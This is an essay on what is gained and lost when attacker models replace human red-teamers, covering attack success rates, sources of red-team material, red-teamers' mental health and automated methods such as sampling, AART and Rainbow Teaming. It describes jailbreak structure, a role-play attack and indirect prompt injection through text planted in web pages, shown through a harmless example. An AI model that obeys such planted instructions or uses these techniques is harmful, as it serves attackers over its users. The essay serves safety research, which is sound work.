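# What is lost when models replace people in writing harmful red-team material

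## What red-team material is and who writes it

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The US military coined the term during the Cold War for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy. The colour was red because the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the word and the method, and AI developers then took them from computer security, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024).

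Red-team material consists of prompts and whole conversations written to get a chatbot to produce what it should not, such as hateful remarks, private information or help with a crime. In the early 2020s people wrote much of it by hand. Substitution, which means having a model write it instead, has since become common. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gathered 228 published exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. The share in companies' everyday testing, which is not always published, could be quite different. The usual reasons for substitution are money, time and scale. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists skilled staff, long planning and slow execution among the burdens of manual work. Another reason is the distress that the writing can cause.

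### How a test works

The model under test is the target model. The attacker is whoever writes the prompts, either a person or an attacker model. A judge decides whether the target's answer was harmful. The judge can be a person, but in large tests it is usually a judge model or a simpler program.

Developers train most chatbots to refuse plainly harmful requests, so a blunt request often fails. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) divide a jailbreak into a base prompt, which states the harmful goal, and a transformation, which rewords the base prompt or adds to it so that the target model complies.

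*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tester who asks the target model for a piece of fake news. The model answers with a headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza and notes that the story is false. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on how the answer is scored. A program that only looks for refusal phrases finds none and scores the answer 1, a success. A safety classifier (a model that sorts text into harmful and harmless) may give it 1 or 0, depending on whether misinformation is one of its categories. A human reader may well decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone and give it 0.

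The attack success rate is the average of such scores. Take *n* base prompts P₁ to Pₙ, a target L, a transformation τ and a judge J that returns 1 or 0. With one try per prompt,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ).

The evaluator transforms each base prompt, sends it to the target, and has the judge compare the answer with the original request. The final score is the number of ones the judge gives divided by the number of prompts.

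Many published rates allow more than one try, which changes what they measure. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a comparison on a Llama 2 chat model from 2023, in which researchers reported 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. The rival was scored on one answer per prompt, while the new method generated 392 and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so most of an apparent advantage can come from the extra tries alone.

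The success rate of human attackers also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an open competition in which 464 people tried to mislead AI agents through instructions planted in the material the agents read. They held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 12.8% per submission or 3.2% per chat, but the per-chat rate may be too low because nobody judged the chats that participants didn't submit.

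### Two uses, and what a gap does to each

Developers test a model with red-team material by sending it the prompts and counting the failures. They also use the prompts and the judged answers to train the model to avoid certain responses. Anthropic's policy summary, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, lists both uses, and *SafetyPrompts* (2024) likewise reviews open datasets for "evaluating and improving" the safety of language models.

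If a test set lacks some kind of prompt, it can't show whether the model fails on such prompts, so a good score gives people unwarranted reassurance. When the training data lacks them, nobody has corrected the model's behaviour on them, and that behaviour may remain until a user triggers it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a gap in its safety training. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could get past its safeguards in languages for which little training text exists, because its safety training had not included such attacks.

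A test can reveal a gap in the training data only if the test doesn't have the same gap. Shared gaps are a real risk because teams reuse each other's material, and later teams can easily leave out whatever the first team left out. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* mentions that others have downloaded one of the company's red-team datasets hundreds of thousands of times while trying to make their own models safer. Teams also reuse harm taxonomies, the lists of harm categories that a test is built to cover. Of the 76 research papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 53 reused an existing taxonomy and only four proposed a new one.

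### Where human material comes from

Some red-team material comes from the developers' own employees, who know the system and can start before anyone outside has access. Gillespie and colleagues point out in an essay that these employees may have little training in the languages, cultures, history or law needed to understand a harm, and may not be free to speak publicly about what they find. They argue from the history of social media rather than from new data on red teams, noting that companies that first relied on their own staff often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced.

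Contracted experts fill part of that gap. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) say in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that outsiders bring knowledge of regional politics, cultural contexts, law and medicine. They also report that scientists helped OpenAI test how well its o1 models could plan biological experiments. The choice of experts still biases the results. Gillespie and colleagues report that more than 50 people tested GPT-4 before its release, and that they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the industry's name for work against abuse on its platforms.

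Hired annotators and crowdworkers write red-team material on request, often for training. In *LLM360 K2* (2025), the developers of an open model had six annotators write roughly 1,200 seed prompts, which are examples that can be used to generate more material. The annotators worked from a taxonomy of more than 120 categories, which the developers had expanded from 60, partly to cover harms specific to a region.

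Open competitions attract people whom no company would have thought to hire. At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers attacked large language models, including novices and children. Competition entries can also be reused after the event. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) filtered a competition's entries with a strict judge model, kept 4,700 attacks, and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition.

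The last source is ordinary users, most of whom don't know they are contributing. They try things on a public chatbot out of curiosity or malice, and someone later collects the attempts. The K2 developers, for instance, added a public dataset called ToxicChat, whose 10,166 entries come from real users' conversations with a chatbot.

### The crowdworker attacks of 2022

The best-documented early collection is Anthropic's. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers in the United States produced 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. Most worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

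The researchers gave workers loose instructions and did not define "harmful". They told workers to "make the AI behave badly", to be creative, and to ask open questions on sensitive subjects instead of trying to get it to swear. Feffer and colleagues reprint the instructions, which suggest four topics and ask workers to make up their own. The suggested topics were the assistant's views of people from different cultures, a general chat that drifts into inappropriate remarks, a request for help with something illegal, and offensive statements obtained without asking for them directly. Workers had to keep to one topic per attack and describe their plan beforehand. The researchers warned them about the content and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for it.

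After each message, the worker saw two answers from the assistant and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers used the choices workers made while attacking one large model to train a second model to score answers for harm, and they used those scores to build safer versions of the assistant. They also used the attacks on all the versions as a test. Among versions trained by reinforcement learning with the scores as reward, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other kinds showed no clear trend with size.

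This collection does not include every kind of attack people can find. About 50 workers produced about 80% of it, and some reused the same template because the platform paid by the task. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks on their ability to write it. The researchers could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they had limited how much they prescribed to avoid stifling creativity. In informal testing, Anthropic's own staff found a successful class of attack, in which the assistant plays a malevolent character, that the few hundred paid workers had missed. It worked on a version that had already been through reinforcement learning. A model that replaces people in red teaming may be replacing either paid workers or insiders, and the two groups can find different attacks.

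Ganguli and colleagues wrote that manual red-teaming is expensive and possibly slow. They planned to compare the success and diversity of manual and automated attacks.

### What has to be compared

Given the same target and budget, which failures would only people find, and which would only a model find?

Replacing people with an attacker model loses the distinct failures that only people find and gains those that only the model finds. Success rates alone don't show which failures these are, because two attackers who each succeed on 30% of their prompts may have found the same weaknesses or completely different ones. Counting successes is not much better, since a hundred successes from one worker's template may all exploit a single weakness.

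Fixing the budget is awkward because a budget can mean queries, hours or money. Ganguli and colleagues paid their crowdworkers at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack, and estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Feffer and colleagues, in an experiment with 22,500 attacks, used an attacker model small enough to run on a single graphics card. The same money will therefore tend to buy many more attempts from a model than from a person. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) fixes the number of queries instead, which removes that advantage. Comparing attackers at equal cost is probably more useful to a company deciding how to spend its testing money, while comparing them at equal numbers of queries shows which is more skilful per attempt.

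The instructions matter as well, and published comparisons can easily overlook them. Feffer and colleagues gave one attacker model 45 versions of real instructions, which differed in their original source, in the harm they named and in how precisely they named it. Moving to a different area of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24. Moving to a different target shifted them by about 1.31, which is hardly more. In practice people and models also get different kinds of instructions. Those for people tend to name a specific field and set limits on what the tester may do, while those for models tend to speak of harm in general and often tell the attacker that no ethical limits apply. A study that sets people against a model may thus be comparing two sets of instructions as well as two kinds of attacker. (The experiment had no human attackers, so how far wording sways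 people remains open.)

Three different things could go missing when a model takes over the writing, and a model might keep one while losing another.

One is inventing new ways to attack, even when the harm itself is familiar. For example, OpenAI had already banned sexually explicit pictures from its image generator DALL-E, but testers found a new way around the ban by using what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms.

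Local knowledge means knowing what hurts people, deceives them or breaks the law in a particular language or place. One exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, from the Korean university KAIST, dealt with stereotypes about *jibangdae*, universities outside the Seoul area. Its participants had lived experience of stereotypes in Korea. An attacker without that background might write fluent Korean but not know which remarks would hurt.

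The remaining loss is the ability to notice harms that don't yet have a category. While testing GPT-4o's speech in 2024, red-teamers found cases in which the model answered in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. A judge that checks answers against a list of harms would have missed these cases unless voice imitation was already on the list.

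## How writing harmful prompts affects workers and what automation removes

Gillespie and colleagues divide the work of writing red-team material into three jobs. The tester takes on the persona of an adversary, such as a harasser or a terrorist, invents a plan that this adversary might use against the system, and judges how harmful the system's answer is. The persona can also be innocent, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice, to test whether the model makes things worse. Playing either part convincingly can take research. A worker whom Zhang, Amores and colleagues interviewed for *AURA* (2024) had to read white supremacist blogs, learn how people there use language, and bring that language back to the team.

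Most research on the mental health of people who handle disturbing content is about content moderators, who review what people post online and decide what to remove. They mostly read and judge such content rather than write it.

### Why inventing harm may injure differently from viewing it

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral code. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red-teamers face a particular risk of it because they help create the harmful material instead of only looking at it. The paper cites studies of US veterans in which those who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than those who hadn't, even after researchers accounted for how much violence each had seen.

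Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can be distressing even though red-teamers don't kill or hurt anyone. They point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave a computer-generated learner electric shocks for wrong answers. The participants knew the learner wasn't real and still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker when the learner communicated only by text, which is how many red-teamers deal with their target. The experiment makes short-term stress plausible, but it provides little evidence about guilt that lasts for months.

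Playing a part may carry its own risk. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients for medical trainees and then developed similar symptoms in their daily lives. Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teamers to undercover police, who sometimes suffer a "loss of self" after long periods of breaking rules for a good cause. They also quote a red-teamer's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A red-teamer who takes that seriously could come to see their skill at the job as evidence of bad character.

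Secrecy can make all of this harder to deal with. Non-disclosure agreements limit what red-teamers may say about their work, and some may keep quiet at home to spare their families. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 166 moderators working for international contractors, in which those who had told fewer people about their job had worse symptoms of depression. Among the 90 who had experienced an event that meets the diagnostic criteria for trauma, those who had told fewer people also had worse PTSD symptoms. Secrecy may not be the cause, since people who feel worse may talk less.

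### What researchers have found among red-teamers

In the summer of 2023 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who worked in content moderation, data labelling or red-teaming, and interviewed 22. Some described guilt outside working hours, or could no longer watch films with severe violence. The researchers concluded that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making the model produce something harmful.

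Only nine of the 67 survey participants did any red-teaming, though, and five of those also did other content work. The nine had a median exposure of 15 hours a week, while most people in the survey spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare across the whole survey. When the researchers later showed their list of 11 problems to 14 content workers in workshops, moral injury was among the three that the workers agreed with least. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the workshops are weak evidence against moral injury in red-teaming, but the evidence for it is also weak.

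*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a Korean experiment in which 20 students and graduates of *jibangdae* spent 45 minutes getting chatbots to express prejudice against people like them. The researchers measured participants before and after the task. Distress rose by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is large by the usual standards in psychology, and negative mood rose almost as much. Participants also came away thinking that others valued their group less, though their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions, such as shame or a pounding heart, that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

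Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Several were proud of their successful attacks, and some felt they were protecting people who, like them, came from regional universities. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group and took their second measurement straight after the task, so they can't say how long the distress lasted or how much of it came from writing the attacks rather than reading insults. One participant's experience suggests that writing can hurt by itself. None of his attacks worked, but he was ashamed of having to keep presenting himself as inferior to provoke the chatbot. The experiment may also understate the risk to an ordinary workforce, because the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

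The crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models in 2022 seem to have had a much better experience. Through surveys and informal feedback, Ganguli and colleagues found that the workers enjoyed the task and did not experience significant negative emotions. They chose their own topics, did not have to elicit insults against their own group, and could stop after one set of conversations. Those who hated the work presumably did stop, so the feedback could easily overrepresent the prolific few who liked it. The company that set the task also gathered the feedback. Even so, a fairly large group of people did real red-teaming and mostly didn't mind it, so it would be wrong to assume that the work harms everyone who does it.

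The employer makes a difference too. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, and found that most companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman at an e-commerce company said that her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. She said that men who complained had left or gone to other work, and that the managers considered women more "stable" and less likely to quit. This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women, but it shows how a team can protect some members at the expense of others.

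Research specific to red-teamers was still sparse in 2026. The 22 interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), for example, covered how practitioners build and reuse datasets, categorize harms and evaluate models. A survey of several hundred red-teamers, with a comparison group and about a year of follow-up, would help most.

### How much of the case comes from content moderation

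Much of the evidence that writing harmful prompts affects workers comes from other kinds of work. Pendse and colleagues collected no new data and reason from actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators. The evidence can also seem stronger when one paper cites another. They cite *AURA* for poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance in red-teamers, but Zhang and colleagues reported these for content workers in general, and 58 of the 67 people in their survey did no red-teaming.

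Moderation seems to be associated with worse mental health, but estimates of how many moderators are ill depend heavily on whether they come from questionnaires or clinical interviews. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed international moderators and found that about 26% scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD. They then studied a second group, in the United States, using both the questionnaire and clinical interviews. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one of the 19. The interviewers still rated the moderators' symptoms as clearly more severe than those of 26 technical-support workers and data labellers.

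In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2025) reviewed 143 papers that validate psychological measures in related occupations. They found 12 measures that researchers could adapt to content reviewing, but also serious gaps in validity in the regions where this work is common. A cut-off that works well for American patients may flag too many or too few reviewers in India or the Philippines, and nobody can tell which without local validation.

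The result hardest to reconcile with the case for automation is that, among the international moderators, the number of hours a day spent on distressing content did not significantly predict symptoms of PTSD or depression. Negative habits of thought and distress about intrusive memories did. Earlier surveys by other researchers had found that more exposure went with more distress, so the question is open. If hours matter less than people assume, using automation to reduce them will also help workers less than expected.

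### The argument for substitution

The argument for sparing people by using a model has four premises:

- Writing red-team material harms some of the people who do it.
- Much of the harm comes from the parts of the job that a model can take over.
- Handing over those parts reduces people's exposure overall.
- No milder measure would protect them as well.

Researchers who build automated tools give worker protection as a reason. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, attributes interest in automation to both the difficulty of scaling human work and the wish to protect red-teamers from too much harmful content. Gillespie and colleagues quote the phrase "rather unsavory work" from Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper on training models with feedback from AI. Such statements show that the concern exists, but not how much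 weight any company gave it against cost and speed in its decision.

Cost and speed are reasons to automate every kind of attack, but worker protection is a reason to automate only the kinds that disturb people, such as those involving graphic violence, not attempts to make a shop's chatbot promise a false refund. A company that automated mainly to protect its workers would start with the most distressing categories and record people's exposure before and after automation. None of the studies of workers described above made that comparison.

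It is reasonable to think that writing harmful prompts hurts some workers. Kim and colleagues found acute distress using validated scales, although their task was unusually personal. The evidence for lasting harm comes from a few interviews and from comparisons with other occupations, and nobody knows how common such harm is.

Some direct evidence suggests that people feel worse about harm they have invented themselves. One worker interviewed by Zhang and colleagues used a prepared list of prompts and found it reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." Deng and colleagues saw something similar when 11 industry practitioners tried a tool that rewrites prompts to suit a persona the user describes. People who described a persona in the third person were more willing to push towards sensitive material than those who wrote as themselves. One participant said, "Writing 'I' felt too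 close and I kept pulling back." Deng and colleagues' study was small, and every participant went through the sessions in the same order.

Participants in the Korean experiment also found it painful to read the chatbots' answers. One said it felt as if the whole world were speaking to her, because the model had learned from society. With an attacker model, she would not have had to write the prompts, but if she still had to judge the answers, she would have read much the same insults.

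Automation may not reduce workers' overall exposure to harmful material. An attacker model takes over most of the work of adopting personas and inventing plans, but people often still write the seeds. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that human experts have to supply the first examples in any field where none exist. People could also end up reading more harmful material than before. Suppose a team writes 1,000 prompts by hand and reads all 1,000 answers, then switches to an attacker model that writes 100,000 prompts and a judge model that scores the answers. Judge models make mistakes, so people check a sample. If they check 1%, they read as many answers as before, and if they check 5%, they read five times as many. The sample may also be worse than the old material, because a team that wants to confirm its successes will mostly check answers the judge scored as harmful.

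A company can limit this by fixing the number of answers that people read, however many the attacker model produces. It then has to trust the judge model with a larger share of them. Practitioners have been reluctant to do that. Of the 15 red-teamers with whom Ren and colleagues discussed automated tools, 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available. One said that some content still required manual review because the tools couldn't judge it accurately. (The interviews appeared in 2025, and tools have improved since.)

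Building automatic labelling tools also exposes people to harmful content. Another of these interviewees described long hours of labelling such content to train the tools, and compared the question of whether the tools protect red-teamers to the chicken and the egg. The burden might be worth it if a few people label material once and spare many others later. But the labellers may work for an outside contractor and never appear in the red team's own records.

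Pendse and colleagues add that automation could leave people with the most disturbing part of the work. Attacker models may do worst on rare and extreme content that their training data hardly covers, so human testers would get that content and little else. They wouldn't have the relief of following an unpleasant conversation with a silly one, as a crowdworker in 2022 could.

Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation may make the remaining human work even more invisible and divert resources from caring for the people who do it. A manager who believes a process is automatic has little reason to budget for counselling. Red teams in China were already small, and some of their members felt outnumbered by the developers whose systems they attacked. If automation shrinks such a team further, those who stay will also have fewer colleagues who understand the job.

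Some workers would lose something they value if models replaced them. The crowdworkers in the 2022 project felt motivated by a mission to make AI less harmful, and several of the Korean participants welcomed a rare chance to talk openly about discrimination. They also had the knowledge the exercise needed. For stereotypes, at least, the people best equipped to write the material may be the ones it hurts most, so replacing them to protect them also removes their expertise.

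### Protecting people without replacing them

Several measures could make the work safer while people go on doing it. Hardly anyone has tested them on red-teamers.

The simplest protections are warnings and the freedom to refuse a topic. Ganguli and colleagues used both, and their workers reported few problems. That is encouraging, but it proves little without a comparison group that had neither protection. Freedom to refuse also depends on a worker's position. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be able to turn down a request to red-team. When some people do refuse, the work can fall to colleagues with less power, as the Chinese example suggests. Refusals can also leave a subject untested if everyone on a team avoids it.

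Rotation limits how long anyone spends on one kind of material. Pendse and colleagues borrow the idea from social work, where researchers have recommended varied caseloads to prevent exhaustion. In the *AURA* survey, people who worked with harmful content for longer stretches tended to sleep worse. That supports shorter sessions, but the finding that daily hours did not predict moderators' symptoms is evidence against them.

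De-roling comes from the theatre. After a performance, actors do something to remind themselves who they are apart from the character, and they may also talk with others about how the part felt. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could picture the malicious user as a separate person working alongside them, or use a separate computer profile for attacks. The closest thing to evidence that this helps is that practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study found it easier to write in the third person. But Deng and colleagues note that the extra distance may make prompts less like what real users would write.

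The evidence for peer support is somewhat better, though it comes from moderators. Pendse and colleagues cite a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed. Distress was also lower where mental health services were available, but using them made no significant difference. The people in the worst state are probably the most likely to seek counselling, so this result doesn't show that it fails.

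Low use of counselling is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, and 48 of the 67 used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers did. Some red-teamers may not have needed it. One of those interviewed did not feel affected enough to join, while another worker said wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff who work for outside suppliers. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who call a red-teaming event safe because nobody went to the therapists on call. People may stay away because they fear for their jobs or feel ashamed.

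Secure employment could help with several of these problems, since permanent staff are more likely to have health insurance and can refuse a task with less fear. Pendse and colleagues mention a moderator who had to ask better-insured colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Good pay doesn't seem to be enough. In a study by Gauthier and colleagues, more than half of the American moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while most of the international group earned $30,000 or less. Yet about 26% of each group scored above the PTSD cut-off. This is weak evidence, because the study included only 19 Americans and the groups differed in many other ways. Among the international moderators, those who worked in a culture where wellbeing was taken seriously tended to have less depression.

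The premise that no milder measure would work as well is therefore the weakest of the four. Researchers haven't compared these practices with automation, and a company could try most of them within weeks. They would also help the people who still read the answers after automation.

### Child sexual abuse material

The case for sparing people this work is strongest when the material is most disturbing. Of the 19 American moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study, 17 had reviewed content showing physical or sexual abuse of children. One red-teamer in *AURA* also had to generate and test material that included child endangerment.

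In the United Kingdom, as in many other countries, it is a crime to create or possess sexual abuse images of children, including realistic ones made by a computer. A tester who asks an image model for such a picture and gets it may have committed an offence, whatever their purpose. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked without legal risk, and might learn of a failure only after someone had abused the model.

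In November 2025 the UK government proposed a way around this in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers, who could then legally test whether a model can produce abuse images. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing.

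A company using an attacker model would still need permission, because a successful attack makes the target produce an illegal image, which is then on the company's computers. Automation could reduce the number of people who see these images if a classifier can score them reliably. Someone would still have to check the classifier, and for this material that person needs legal authority as well as psychological support.

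## How a model writes red-team material

Most automated systems go through the same steps. People choose which categories of harm to test, and a model turns them into specific goals. An attacker model writes prompts that pursue those goals, a program sends the prompts to the target, and a judge scores the answers. The attacker then revises the prompts that failed, and a filter removes near-duplicates.

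A harmless goal can illustrate each step. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of getting an AI assistant to urge its user to exercise every day. Suppose the user has asked only for train times. The assistant looks them up on a web page where an attacker has planted text, gives the times, and adds a lecture about exercise. The advice is harmless, but the assistant has followed an attacker's instructions, and another attacker could plant harmful ones.

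### From a category to a prompt

The category here is "the assistant follows instructions planted in material it reads". People choose the categories themselves or use someone else's. If a team lists only hate speech and help with crime, the exercise goal will rarely come up, because every later step works from the list.

A model can write the goals. Beutel and colleagues gave a model two examples and asked for 200 more. Each goal has an instruction for the attacker (persuade the user to exercise daily) and a criterion for the judge (the answer urges daily exercise). People choose the examples and decide whether to edit the model's list. A goal of a few words easily leaves out context, such as who the user is. Daily exercise is good advice for most people but bad advice for someone with an eating disorder who already exercises too much.

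Next, the attacker model receives the goal and a seed, and rewrites the seed to make it more likely to work. Here the seed is a plain request that any AI reading the page recommend exercise. People still choose the attacker model, its instructions and the seeds. The attacker tends to write text that resembles its seeds or was common in its training data, so an unusual approach may never appear.

### From a prompt to a revised attack

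A program puts the planted text into the web page, asks the target for the train times and records the answer. People decide which version of the target to test, with what settings, and how many tries to allow. These choices can change the result a great deal, so a test with the wrong settings doesn't measure the product people use. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) attacked a small Llama 2 chat model with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation. With a system prompt that stressed safety, 51% of the final attack prompts worked, compared with 92% without one.

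The judge model then reads the answer and estimates the probability that it urges daily exercise. People write the criterion and decide what probability counts as a success. Judges make mistakes, but even a perfect judge would check only that criterion. If the planted text makes the assistant give the wrong train times, and the answer never mentions exercise, the judge records a failed attack and the results don't show the error.

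The attacker can reword a prompt that fails, and the system can save one that succeeds as a seed for other goals. People decide what counts as an improvement and when to stop. Since each round builds on earlier successes, the search tends to move towards what already works. A system that saves only successes discards odd attempts that nearly succeeded, even though one of them might have led to a new kind of attack.

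Finally, a filter removes prompts that are too similar, based on shared words or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). People set the similarity threshold. The same planted sentence might work on a page of train times and on a page for people with eating disorders. A filter that compares only the planted sentences would delete one of these prompts, possibly the more important one. A filter could also keep two prompts that use the same trick in different words. Some systems filter before sending prompts to the target, which saves queries.

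### Sampling and filtering

The simplest automated method is to have a model write many prompts and keep the ones that work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind with a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted only with the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million different questions, and a classifier checked the chatbot's replies for offensive content. About 3.7% of the questions, 18,444 in total, drew an offensive reply.

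The test still depended on earlier human red-teaming, because the researchers had trained the classifier to detect offensive replies using conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots.

Sampling can easily miss rare kinds of question. If the attacker writes a certain kind once in a million times, there is about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) that half a million independent samples will contain none. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker's biases make some topics and groups of people rarer in its questions, which is partly why they generated so many. They also pointed out that finding no question that causes harm is evidence only about the kinds of question the attacker produces.

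They then tried to raise the success rate. Showing the attacker some of its earlier questions, mostly successful ones, helped without reducing variety much. Fine-tuning it on the successful questions helped about as much but made the questions more alike. Reinforcement learning, which trained the attacker to earn rewards for drawing offensive replies, pushed the success rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". Questions about being invisible often drew offensive replies, so the attacker learned to ask mostly those.

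A penalty for straying too far from the original model limited this collapse onto one successful pattern, but it also made the attacks somewhat less successful. With the strongest penalty the researchers tried, the attacker's questions were about as successful and as varied as questions written by paid people. However, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the attackers trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for plain sampling. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models were concentrating on different failures, which is a reason to use both. The rates are out of date because they come from tests on a 2022 chatbot, but later researchers have repeatedly found the same collapse.

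### Recipes that vary topic and region

With plain sampling, the attacker's habits determine the topics. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google method for setting them in advance. Developers choose how the prompts should vary, such as by type of harm, kind of text requested and region. A model lists values for each, the developers prune the lists and decide how many prompts to allot to each value, and the model writes prompts for the combinations. For the exercise goal, developers might vary the type of web page and the country. Each prompt is labelled with the values it came from, so the developers can check the mix without reading every prompt.

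Radharapu and colleagues demonstrated the method on an imaginary English-language writing tool with users around the world. They deliberately left the model's lists unedited, and the results show why the method includes human review. The list of dangerous and illegal activities included circuses, horse racing and landfills. The list of text types contained a stray line of the model's commentary. Among the 3,269 finished prompts, five regions, including Micronesia, made up 53.4% of all mentions of a region. Cockfighting was among the five most common harms. These keyword counts can miss a prompt that names Rome but not Europe, but no developer would have chosen such a mix. The researchers call human review critical in real use.

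The recipe did produce prompts about many places. About 41% of them named a region from the list, compared with 1.6% of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 collection. The comparison isn't quite fair to the crowdworkers, who weren't asked to write about the world's regions. Naming a place also takes less knowledge than understanding what would hurt or deceive people there.

Radharapu and colleagues warn that the method may miss new kinds of attack, and suggest leaving common problems to machines so that people can look for rare ones. This seems sensible for a recipe, which can fill in every combination of the listed values but can't add one the developers forgot.

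### Search that keeps the best attack in each cell

A recipe doesn't learn from the target's answers. Rainbow Teaming, developed by researchers at Meta and two British universities, does. It uses a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. One round goes like this:

1. The system picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts do badly.
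2. A model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new harm and once to fit the new style.
3. A filter discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced.
5. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

The exercise attack might start in a cell for polite requests, and a rewritten version might later fill the cell for role play. This kind of reuse helps fill more cells. In a harmless version of the method, Samvelyan and colleagues searched for trivia questions that a small model answers wrongly, using a grid of topic, question word and length. The system filled 97% of the cells when it built on earlier questions. When it wrote every question from scratch, it filled 90%, and the empty cells were mostly for short questions.

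In the safety version, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the 100 final prompts worked against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Without the similarity filter, the rate rose to 99%, but the prompts' average overlap in wording also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 (1 means identical), because the same few strong prompts had spread through many cells. A full grid therefore doesn't guarantee 100 different attacks, and setting the filter involves a tradeoff between success rate and variety.

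The grid forces the system to work on every listed category, which plain sampling doesn't. But people fix the rows and columns beforehand, and the system can't add more. It also keeps only one prompt per cell, so if two prompts in the same cell exploit different weaknesses, it deletes the less harmful one.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* requires its search to keep a coverage score above a set minimum, instead of using a grid. The score is the fraction of categories in which at least one prompt causes a serious enough failure. The paper reports full coverage for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, which means that the search found at least one such failure in each of six categories, and failures outside those six could not have changed the score.

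Samvelyan and colleagues also used their prompts for training, and their results show the risk of reusing such material as a test. They trained the small Llama 2 model to refuse 1,200 of the prompts, then tested it on 300 others that the same method had produced against the original model. The success rate of those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts worked. The 300 older prompts made the model look almost perfectly safe because they targeted weaknesses that the training had just repaired.

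### Reinforcement learning with a reward for being different

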